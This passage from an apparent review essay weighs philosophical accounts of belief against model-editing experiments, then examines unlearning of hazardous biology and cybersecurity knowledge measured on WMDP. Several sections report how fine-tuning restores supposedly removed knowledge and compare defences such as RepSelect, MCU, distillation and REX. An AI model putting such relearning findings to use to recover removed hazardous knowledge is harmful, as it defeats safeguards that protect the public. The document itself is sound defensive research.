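Whether an editing experiment supports separately stored beliefs depends on both its results and what counts as a belief, so people who broadly agree about the experiments can still disagree about the conclusion. Some think the results support the 1990 argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. Others think networks hold something separate enough to count as knowledge. Still others think that edits have only ever changed patterns of words, or that a belief doesn't need its own place in the weights.

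### Does no edit change just one belief?

Much of the editing research fits the 1990 claim that facts share weights. Facts with similar keys tend to change together, and when Cai and colleagues let facts share more phrases, editing did more damage to neighbouring facts.

*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a short conceptual essay from ICLR Blogposts, claims that "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." On this account, a network has a fact when similar prompts reliably lead its activations to the same region. Editing reshapes that region, so neighbouring answers may change too. Forgetting makes the old answer less likely without deleting anything.

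Much of the support for this position comes from finding the same problem across different methods. The similarity score of Baser and colleagues predicted collateral change under five editing methods. A flaw in one method could cause unintended changes to other facts, but it would be odd if separate flaws in five methods all changed the same ones.

However, the methods are less independent than they look. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all edit feed-forward matrices using keys computed from the subject's name, so an edit made with any of them can also affect subjects with similar keys. None of them searches the whole network for the least damaging change.

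Some edits have few measured side effects, such as the large batch that Meng and colleagues made to GPT-J with MEMIT. But researchers can only measure side effects on the facts they test, and nobody can test everything a model knows. So nobody has shown that an edit changed exactly one belief, or that no edit could. The experiments do support the weaker claim that facts share weights in the layers people edit.

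### One state behind many answers

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a different standard in 1990, which doesn't require each fact to have a readable record. He wanted something between explicit knowledge, as when a program has a database entry for the capital of France, and mere conformity to a rule, as when a system's inputs and outputs happen to match the rule.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If every cat in the pictures has pointy ears and slitted pupils, the network conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its answers don't reveal which feature it uses. Davies's intermediate notion, tacit knowledge, requires one internal state to be responsible for the whole pattern of answers.

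He set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that belong together in meaning must reach their outputs through a common cause.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must share some property that brings the common cause into play.

Whether these results support separately stored beliefs depends mostly on causal systematicity, that is, whether the same state causes many related outputs. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" with "Paris". One state may produce both answers, or the network may have memorised each sentence separately. We can test this by intervening on the network, since changing a shared state should change both answers, while changing one memorised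 link should change only one.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so no single property marks all the inputs about coffee. Budding replies that requiring exact sameness is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings as nearby input vectors, and she argues that this closeness is enough to send them through the same processing.

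She may even concede too much. A transformer starts with the same vector for a word wherever it appears, apart from any information about its position, and context changes that vector only in later layers. All uses of "coffee" therefore share a property at the start, though "coffee" and "espresso" do not share it.

The architecture shows at most that a model *could* have tacit knowledge. Budding cites ROME as evidence that some models do have it. After an edit to GPT-J, the model usually gave the new answer to reworded prompts too, while its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. This is what we would expect if the edit had changed a common cause. She calls the evidence preliminary. The scores fall short of 100%, the same units may take part in several decisions, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact doesn't reveal the best place to edit it.

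Another problem with using ROME in this way is that it adds a strong signal at the last word of the subject's name, and every rewording that contains the name passes through that point. The new answer could therefore spread to all these rewordings even if the network had memorised each original sentence separately, because the edit itself would have created a common cause that wasn't there before. This worry is realistic because Holmov and colleagues found that the old answer often survives a ROME edit.

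A better test would disable a state the model already has, without adding anything. If the model then failed every wording of a question about a fact but still answered other questions as before, that state would have been the common cause of the lost answers.

Whether a model meets Davies's condition also depends heavily on which pattern is chosen. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL so that it recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" or "odontalgia". Qin and colleagues found that edits in English mostly failed to appear in Chinese, and vice versa. In RippleEdits, however, edits usually carried over to other names for the same person.

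So a model may be causally systematic for English questions that contain a particular name, but not for every way of asking the same thing. Budding's argument works for the narrower pattern. The failures don't rule out a common state behind the wider pattern, because the model might process English and Chinese questions through a shared part of the network that the edit didn't change.

Even if Budding is right, tacit knowledge may not be belief. Some philosophers distinguish the two by how widely a person can use them. A speaker uses a tacit rule of grammar to form sentences and for little else, whereas a belief about trains can help in planning a trip or noticing a lie. Budding sets this dispute aside and claims only that models have an internal structure that explains their answers. An edited fact that affects a model's answers only when the question contains the right name looks more like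 tacit knowledge than belief.

### Knowledge or patterns of words?

Niu and colleagues argue that these edits did not change any knowledge. They dispute the knowledge neuron thesis, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to this thesis, a language model stores facts in its feed-forward layers, and researchers can trace a fact to a handful of hidden units, or neurons.

To find them, Dai and colleagues gave each neuron a score. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct word when the neuron's activation is $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its normal activation. The score is

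$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar w)\,d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the effect of raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level. Basic calculus gives the second equality, which shows that the score is how much the correct word's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero. The search keeps neurons that score highly on a large enough share of the prompts, and it adjusts that share until between two and five neurons remain. The small number of neurons therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the network.

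Niu and colleagues ran the same search on grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", to test BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The search found the same neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". It found a second neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that".

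Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". This is close to the test Davies's condition requires, since it disables an existing state and affects a whole family of answers. But it also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually comes before plural nouns, but it isn't a plural word, since English allows "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

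Silencing it also rarely changed the model's choice. In the worst case, the share of sentences in which the model preferred the grammatical word fell from 100% to 94.8%. In earlier tests on facts, which Niu and colleagues cite, editing the chosen neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

ROME was much better at installing the requested answer, with success rates above 96%, but its edits had little effect on the model's answers to related questions. Niu and colleagues tested this by changing people's fields of work and then asking for their occupations. If Anaxagoras's field is now linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. They also reversed questions about capital cities.

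| | Edit succeeds | Carries over to the occupation | Carries over to the reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96–100% | 52% | 24–25% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 58% | 33–34% |

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit grammar. They made GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with the singular "is". The edit also affected another sentence with "the authors", but not one with "the pilots". They conclude that the feed-forward layers store patterns of which words go together, which they call "token expression patterns", and that these patterns are not knowledge.

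The grammar edits support this conclusion. ROME can make a model write "the authors is" instead of "the authors are" in much the same way as it installs a false fact, although the two phrases don't express different beliefs. A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that a belief has changed.

Some of the other evidence is less persuasive. A precise edit to "the authors" should leave "the pilots" unchanged, and we would call any change there collateral damage. The reversed questions are also partly unfair. After an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, "Rome is the capital of Italy" isn't clearly wrong, because the edit doesn't specify that Italy has lost its capital. This ambiguity doesn't apply when an edited model still associates Ottawa with being Canada's capital. Silencing one neuron might have little effect simply because the network holds the same information elsewhere.

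A shared mechanism also doesn't rule out knowledge of the facts. A person can keep spellings and addresses in the same notebook. Niu and colleagues, who tested older models, limit their conclusion to the feed-forward layers and call for studies of the whole circuit, including attention.

Even if they are right, the network could still store the association of "toothache" with "dentist" separately from that of "tooth pain" with "dentist". The argument therefore bears on *what* the network stores but doesn't settle how separately it stores it.

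Another reason to doubt that edits reach beliefs applies however the edits turn out. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that something can carry information without believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but snow has no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but training to predict text favours whatever internal states predict the text, true or not. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that later training on human feedback can change this, because it can reward truthful answers.

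On this view, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which many editing experiments used, may have had no beliefs to edit, since they learned only to predict text. A chat model trained to be truthful might have beliefs. Experiments on the older models would still provide evidence about how networks store information.

### Belief without a place in the weights

Egan rejects the assumption that beliefs need discrete storage. She objects to an early step in Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument. They claim that no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, and infer that the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. Egan replies that something can be a cause without being a discrete part of the system that realises it.

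She illustrates this with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one cause even if the molecules that make it up form no natural unit in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because biochemists know the single change in DNA that causes the disease. But the principle seems sound, since a traffic jam can make someone late for work even though each car in it is also part of other traffic patterns.

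Egan's positive case rests on what ordinary people mean by "belief". By the age of six or seven, children are competent at explaining other people's actions in terms of beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they or most adults have any view about how the mind stores beliefs. Egan concludes that folk psychology requires inner states that cause behaviour, but does not require the brain or a network to realise them in any particular way.

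She adds that older symbolic models don't keep a record for every belief either. A person believes indefinitely many things, such as that the Space Needle isn't on the Moon, and no model has room for a separate record of each. Defenders of those models give records only to core beliefs and treat the rest as dispositions. So even someone who favors discrete storage can't require one record per belief.

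Egan gives the same reply to Davies, who had argued that networks threaten our picture of ourselves as thinkers. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, seems to use the same grasp of the concept "bachelor" both times. Davies took this to require one internal state behind both inferences. Egan thinks folk psychology implies at most that the person has a single capacity, and that it is up to cognitive scientists to find out how the capacity works.

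She still thinks inner causes matter, because a robot that Martians operated by remote control might behave exactly like a person and have no beliefs of its own.

Interpretive views of belief require even less of a system's internals. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a strong version by Cappelen and Dever, who argue that we readily and literally say that language models answer questions, and that answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions. We are therefore already justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to a model without looking at its mechanisms. If they are right, whether a model's facts share weights is irrelevant to whether it has beliefs.

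But an interpreter still has to make sense of what the model does. Millière and Buckner report an objection by Goldstein and Levinstein that models' answers vary too much from prompt to prompt to reveal stable beliefs. Edited models can be an extreme case of this. Suppose an edited model says in one answer that the Space Needle is in Paris and in another that it is in the United States. An interpreter could ascribe both beliefs to the model, or neither, but has no good reason to say that it simply believes the tower is in Paris. An edit's failure to change related answers therefore counts against ascribing the new belief, even for someone who doesn't care how the model stores facts.

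Herrmann and Levinstein, also discussed in the survey, set stricter requirements for a belief-like state. It should be accurate and logically coherent, researchers should be able to read it the same way across subjects, and the model must use it to guide its output. They found that classifiers trained to detect truth inside models could do worse than chance on negated sentences. The DiCaprio edits that made both "is a citizen of Syria" and "is not a citizen of Syria" more likely would fail the coherence requirement for a similar reason.

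Unlearning is also awkward for the interpretive view, on which a model's beliefs depend only on its behaviour. Suppose one model has unlearned a birthday, another never learned it, and both answer every question alike. On this view, both models have the same beliefs. Yet retraining on *other* birthdays may bring the answer back in the first model and not in the second. An interpreter could count what a model would say after retraining as part of its behaviour, but then its beliefs would depend on differences in the weights, which the view was supposed to exclude.

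Egan's objection is a good reply to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone can change one fact in a model without changing others. That depends on the network, however we define "belief".

### Places, changes and causes

Distinguishing the three meanings of "separately" narrows the disagreement. Cai and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against storage in separate places, though only for the part of the network they edited. Egan doesn't dispute this evidence in her reply, since she denies only that beliefs need separate places.

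Edits that change one fact and leave nearly all others intact suggest that facts can be *changed* separately, provided that the edits alter the old record rather than override it. When retraining a model on some unlearned facts also brings back others, the result doesn't clearly count for or against separate storage, because a single suppression can hide many separately stored facts.

Researchers have done the least to test whether facts are separately *active as causes*, the point on which Ramsey and colleagues were most confident. The multi-hop results in *MQuAKE* offer a hint that a fact can be available to a model without affecting its answer on a given occasion.

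Clouseau's case requires a further test, because he has two beliefs and either would expose the butler. A matching experiment would teach a model two facts that each support the same conclusion, let it reach that conclusion, and disable each fact in turn as it answers. If disabling one fact changed the answer on some occasions and disabling the other changed it on different occasions, the two facts would be separately active. If disabling one always disabled the other, the result would strongly support Ramsey and colleagues' argument.

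### How separate is separate enough?

We ordinarily count beliefs as separate even if losing one slightly affects another. If Henry forgets where his keys are and also becomes slightly less sure that there is milk in the refrigerator, we would still say that he forgot one thing. Budding similarly treats high but imperfect editing scores as support. It therefore seems better to treat the discreteness of a network's facts as a matter of degree.

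Niu and colleagues provide one possible measure. For each of $n$ prompts, they list the scores of all the neurons and scale the list to length 1. They put the lists side by side in a matrix and find its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, which captures how far the lists point in a common direction. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The result is 1 if all the lists are parallel and 0 if they are all perpendicular. For two prompts, it is the absolute value of the cosine between their lists. Across the factual relations that Niu and colleagues report, it ranged from about 0.26 to 0.68.

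A single $R^2$ for a mixed set of prompts can be misleading, however. With two wordings of each of two facts, $R^2$ for the four prompts is 1/3 if the wordings of each fact use identical neurons and the two facts share no neurons. It is also 1/3 if all four prompts overlap equally, with a cosine of 1/3 between every pair, but only the first network is divided by fact. We would have to measure similarity *within* a fact and *between* facts separately. Davies's condition requires high similarity within a fact, and separate storage requires low similarity between facts.

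Even low overlap isn't quite the right thing to ask for, because a careful edit can avoid damage when keys overlap. For a linear memory with keys of length 1, a more useful quantity is the part of a key that the other keys can't reproduce:

$$d_i = \min_{c}\Big\lVert k_i - \sum_{j \neq i} c_j k_j \Big\rVert$$

$d_i$ is 1 if the key for fact $i$ is perpendicular to all the other keys and 0 if it is a weighted sum of them. The smallest update that changes fact $i$ and leaves every other fact alone is $1/d_i$ times as large as the smallest update that changes fact $i$ when the other facts are allowed to change too.

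| Memory | Overlap between keys | $d_i$ | Relative size of a clean edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Two facts | 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Many facts, each with its own weight, plus one shared topic weight | 0.5 | about 0.71 | about 1.4 |
| Three facts in two dimensions | varies | 0 | No clean edit |

In the third row, $d_i$ never falls below 0.71, however many facts the topic contains, because each fact keeps a weight of its own. By this measure, the memory is therefore fairly separate even though all its keys overlap. Facts can be more or less independent, and a clean edit gets harder as $d_i$ falls, but it becomes impossible only when $d_i$ reaches zero.

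We could extend this to a whole network by replacing each key with the gradient of a fact's answer and measuring how much of that gradient can't be reproduced by any combination of the others. In a model with billions of weights, this value would probably be above zero for most facts on any list short enough to test. Checking only whether it is above zero would then be too easy a test to pass, and the useful information would be the size of the value.

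Like gradient similarity, though, this would be only a rough guide to what real edits do. The value also depends on which other facts are on the list. Adding more can only lower it, so a fact that looks independent of a thousand others may still depend on facts not yet listed.

How independent the facts need to be also depends on how many changes we plan to make. By Henry's standard, an edit that slightly weakens a neighbouring answer has still changed only one belief. But small losses can add up, so facts that are separate enough for one correction may not be separate enough for a long series.

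## Can hazardous knowledge be removed reliably?

A developer who wants to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model faces three obstacles. The unlearning method may hide the knowledge without removing it. The knowledge may share weights with biology that students and doctors need, so removing the first would also remove some of the second. And even if the knowledge is removed, someone may be able to reconstruct it from what remains in the model.

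Separate storage would solve the problem of shared weights and give a careful method something definite to delete. But people could still work out the deleted knowledge from what remains. If a detective deletes "The butler is lying" from a case file but leaves in the evidence, such as a note that the hotel has closed for the season, the next reader can reach the same conclusion.

### What WMDP measures

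Most experiments on hazardous knowledge use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose questions cover biological, chemical and cyber security. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. Researchers typically make a model unlearn documents from one of these fields, hoping that its accuracy on the related questions will fall to near 25% and its score on MMLU's general exam questions will stay the same.

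The benchmark is only a proxy. It measures how well a model answers questions close to hazardous work, and neither a low score nor a high one establishes how much the model would help someone attempting that work.

Raw scores also need correcting for guessing. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, therefore calculate how much of a model's advantage over guessing has gone. If accuracy was $B$ before unlearning and is $W$ afterwards, this share is

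$$\frac{B - W}{B - 25}$$

In their tests, RMU lowered a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on the biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%, removing 67% of its advantage over guessing. After some ordinary instruction training, the model's accuracy rose back to 78.3%, only 8% of the original advantage short of full recovery.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem of inference with an invented family. A model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, and a developer makes it unlearn this. If the model still names Xavier Ross as Wyatt's father and as Camila's husband, anyone can put the two answers together. Wu and colleagues call unlearning *deep* only if the target no longer follows from the facts that remain. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it has lost, $R$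 a set of rules, and $\Omega$ everything that the rules allow one to deduce. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ then requires

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

There is usually a choice of which other facts to remove. Removing either the fact of who Wyatt's father is or the fact of who Camila's husband is would block this inference. But the model may also be able to infer who Wyatt's parents are from a fact about his brother, or from the same relation stated in reverse, so deeply unlearning one family fact can mean removing more than ten.

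Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. None of the models was newer than Llama 3. They then used four methods to make the models unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Recall measured how much of a sufficient set of facts the model had lost, and accuracy measured how many of the other facts it had kept. No method reached 0.8 on both. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 when its recall was at least 0.8, so the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts when it deeply unlearned a single one.

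Deep unlearning may still be possible despite this result. The methods used only the target fact for training, with no information about which other facts supported it, so a model could lose the supporting facts only as a side effect. If the network stored facts separately, the same training would have left every supporting fact intact and scored very badly on recall. The experiment does show that relying on side effects is a poor substitute for deliberately choosing which facts to remove. The side effects were mostly on facts similar to the target, but they did not closely match the set of relationships that supported it. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts and was only about 0.6 for family relationships.

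The rules also make deduction look more certain than it usually is. Xavier's wife may not be Wyatt's mother, since Xavier might have had him in an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which unlearning removes from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leaves the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the remaining facts make the conclusion likely without proving it. Outside invented families, the remaining facts usually let someone infer the target only with some degree of confidence, so there is no sharp line between targets that follow from those facts and targets that don't.

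### Choosing which facts to cut

A more direct test removes supporting facts on purpose. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, using Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (31 billion) and facts the models already knew from the Harry Potter novels. For each of 100 target facts per model, they searched for chains of other facts that support it. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents. They then made the models unlearn the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, or the targets with a minimum cut. A cut is a set of facts whose removal breaks every chain, and the minimum cut is the one with the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up.

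| Model and method | Facts unlearned | Chains broken | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5, gradient ascent | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5, gradient ascent | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4, NPO with retain training | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
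| Gemma 4, NPO with retain training | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 4, NPO with retain training | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, and partly broken if the model has become less confident. The neighbouring facts are close to the target but belong to no chain.

Removing the supporting facts breaks more chains of inference, and removing only selected ones does less damage than removing them all. But a high score for broken chains can also mean that the model is too damaged to make any inference. After gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, Gemma scored a perfect 1.000 for broken chains, but zero on both neighbouring facts and reasoning.

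Qwen's score of 0.799 is also odd, because most of the chains broke even though the training targeted no supporting facts. Some targets may lie on one another's chains, since Wang and colleagues picked the facts with the most support. The rest of the breakage looks like a side effect of the training, and its extent depended on the training method. When they froze Qwen's weights and trained a small add-on instead, gradient ascent on the targets scored only 0.109.

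The score measures the models' answers, so it can't show whether the supporting facts have been removed or just hidden. A model could pass this test and then regain both the target fact and its supporting facts after retraining.

The minimum cut also shows that removing one fact can require removing others, however they are stored. Even in a word processor, Clouseau would have to delete a true and useful sentence about the hotel to stop a reader from identifying the butler. If a model always loses other facts when one is lastingly removed, part of that loss may be logically unavoidable, and only the rest is evidence of shared weights. For hazardous knowledge, the unavoidable part could be large, because the supporting facts may include textbook chemistry. The cut also became less effective in Qwen as the list of targets grew. The average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets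 to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search had missed more of the chains for the added targets.

### Updates aimed at what is specific to the target

A document about a dangerous virus consists mostly of harmless material, such as common English words and general virology, and contains only a few facts that a developer might want to remove. An unlearning run can make the whole document less probable largely by disturbing the harmless material.

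Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found signs of this in Llama 3.1. They looked for the directions in which the model's activations vary most on WMDP's biology texts. The strongest directions corresponded to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", while weaker ones held more specific content. The 50 strongest also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on the texts worth keeping. Among the directions they analysed, ordinary unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their weight changes into those 50, and retraining on hazardous text put 34% there. So retraining tends to push back along the directions that unlearning used. These directions are like the topic weight in the earlier example of a small memory.

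RepSelect weakens the strong directions before each update. The change to a feed-forward matrix is a sum of products, each combining an activation $a$ with a gradient. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the strongest directions and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ their singular values, the smallest of which is $\lambda_{\min}$, RepSelect replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

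A direction with a singular value twenty times the smallest keeps a twentieth of its influence, while directions outside the list keep all of theirs. RepSelect treats the gradients the same way. The version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend divides each direction by its variance on the texts to keep, as $C^{-1}$ does in ROME's formula. Both favour changes that have little effect on how the model handles other inputs.

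Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five targets, three of which were bodies of knowledge. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small, fixed amount. They then retrained the models on some of the unwanted material and tested them on different items. In all fifteen comparisons, RepSelect kept the probability of the unwanted answers further below its original level than the best of the other methods did, by a factor of 4 to 40. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

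Those factors somewhat overstate RepSelect's advantage, because the rival methods had achieved so little. On the biology questions, NPO and RMU barely changed Llama's answers before reaching the limit on disruption. The absolute figures are more persuasive. After RepSelect, Llama gave the correct biology answers an average probability of 0.017 per token, and retraining raised this only to 0.033.

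Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, arrived at the same idea by measuring what retraining restores. In Llama 3.1, it often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strongest directions and much less along the weaker ones, which they call minor components. Their theory gives the fraction restored along a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$, after $T$ steps of retraining, as approximately

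$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 95% of the change along one direction, it has undone 26% along a direction with a tenth of the variance and 3% along one with a hundredth.

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the strongest directions from the activations before measuring how well the model has forgotten, which pushes the changes into the remaining directions. It can be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the weight updates much as RepSelect does. They used Deeb and Roger's test of held-out recovery, retraining on 80% of the facts. The table shows results for the cybersecurity questions, using an unlearning method called MLP Breaking.

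| | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU on its own made little difference, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Together they kept recovery low with almost no drop in MMLU. A lower score isn't always better, as the 20.2% in the fourth row suggests. A model with no information about the answers should get about 25%, so unless the 20.2% is due to chance on a small test, the model must have been using some information to avoid the correct options.

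Judging whether the 31.6% score reflects removal requires knowing what a model that never learned the material would score after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger's control model reached 31.2% on invented birthdays, but questions about cyber security probably share more content, so the baseline for them could be higher. The formula also predicts that enough retraining eventually restores every direction, which is a reason for caution. Xiao and colleagues argue that the pushes along minor directions cancel out across examples and so never restore them. If that argument fails, the method only makes hidden knowledge slower to recover.

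These are still the best results for removing knowledge from a finished model. They also indicate that a topic's facts have some directions of their own, alongside those they share with other knowledge, as one would expect if storage overlaps but has spare capacity. But MMLU is a coarse check on the model's remaining knowledge, and it may miss losses in the subjects closest to the target.

Another approach chooses the depth of the intervention separately for each fact. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, copied the activations at one layer of a model that knew some invented facts into the same layer of a model that didn't. The second model then predicted all the missing words, compared with 61% on its own. A copy made at the last layer would carry over the finished answer, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. More usefully, the layer from which copying worked varied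 widely between facts, so a method that disrupts the same layer for every fact will intervene too early for some and too late for others.

### Copying only the behaviour

Distillation avoids the need to find which weights to change. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tried an idealised form of unlearning, training a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning still undid the unlearning. But when they trained a network with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model, the new network learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted abilities.

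The two results fit together if one asks how the information could reach the final weights. A model that already knows a fact can learn to give an ignorant model's answers and keep the fact. A fresh network has nothing to keep, and learns about the fact only through its teacher's outputs. If $Y$ is the answer, $O$ the outputs that the new network learns from, and $\theta'$ its weights, then

$$I(\theta';\,Y) \;\le\; I(O;\,Y)$$

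provided that nothing else in the training depends on $Y$. Distillation therefore turns hiding into removal, but only to the extent that the hiding was complete. A teacher that avoids correct answers more often than chance would pass on information about them.

The drawback is the compute required, which Sondej and colleagues put on the order of pretraining. Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the noisy copy to imitate the original unlearned model. They report that it made unlearning more robust on WMDP. The amount of noise presumably determines the trade-off between compute and robustness, since a lightly damaged copy takes little compute to repair but may still contain some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

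### Keeping the knowledge out, or in a part that comes off

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet has more options, the simplest of which is to filter the training data. If no remaining text states or implies the answer, the weights can't store it, and retraining on other facts can't bring it back. But a crude filter misses some dangerous texts or removes useful biology along with them, and filtering can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. Even with a perfect filter, a model can still guess or infer some answers, as the tests on BBC news articles showed.

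Developers can also keep hazardous texts in the training data and try to control which parts of the network those texts change. Jin and colleagues describe several such methods. Gradient routing lets chosen training data change only certain parts of the network, which developers can then disable. SGTM applies a similar restriction, called selective gradient masking, throughout pretraining and then removes the designated weights. Both require training a model from scratch because they work by preventing the knowledge from spreading.

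Jin and colleagues propose REX, a method meant to achieve the same separation in a model that has already learned the material. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues add eight experts to every layer, each a copy of an existing expert that is used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weaken the originals. In further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, which are switched off while general text changes only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. Jin and colleagues then delete these and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

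The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data that excluded life science.

| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

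Putting the deleted experts back into the Qwen model, with no other change, raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. This is good evidence that the knowledge now depended on those experts. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen ordinary experts had almost no effect.

The separation was less complete in Intern-S2. Deleting the new experts lowered its score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step lowered it further to 29.6%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 55.0%. RMU is known to hide knowledge, so it isn't surprising that the model relying on it most also recovered the most.

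The comparison after fine-tuning also favours REX because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model with the removable experts attached, then deleted them along with anything they had relearned. This makes sense for a developer who fine-tunes before release. But someone who downloads the released model will fine-tune it without those experts, so any hazardous knowledge it regains will stay in the model.

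Removing the biological knowledge lowered MMLU scores by 4.0 to 5.6 points. Biology and health make up only 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, which implies that accuracy in those subjects fell by between 15 and 28 points. RMU alone left Qwen's MMLU score unchanged at 82.4%, but nearly all of the hazardous knowledge came back. The method that best preserved neighbouring knowledge therefore also removed the least. If that pattern held across many methods, it would suggest that hazardous biology shares storage with ordinary biology, though the way the training texts were divided could also be responsible. REX used a collection of biology papers and a collection of general web pages to learn what to separate, so it may have grouped ordinary biology with the hazardous material.

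Unlearning cybersecurity knowledge did less damage to general performance. Qwen's score on the hazardous questions fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and stayed there after fine-tuning, while its MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. The MMLU drop may be smaller because the test contains fewer questions close to cybersecurity.

These remedies have not been ranked on a common test. Sondej and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues retrained their models on hazardous material and then tested them on different items, which is demanding. Jin and colleagues retrained on general instruction data, from which a model can relearn less. REX has the advantage of having been tested on much larger models, while Xiao and colleagues tested mainly a model with 8 billion parameters. Running Deeb and Roger's test on a released REX model with its experts removed would make the comparison fairer.

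Models could also keep facts in a store outside the weights, as SCR did with new facts in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Deleting a fact from such a store is as clean as deleting a sentence from a document. But SCR was added to an ordinary model that had already learned its old facts in its weights. To remove a fact by deleting its entry, the developer would have to train the model to look facts up without memorising them, and then check that it can't answer once the entry is gone.

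### What designed separation implies

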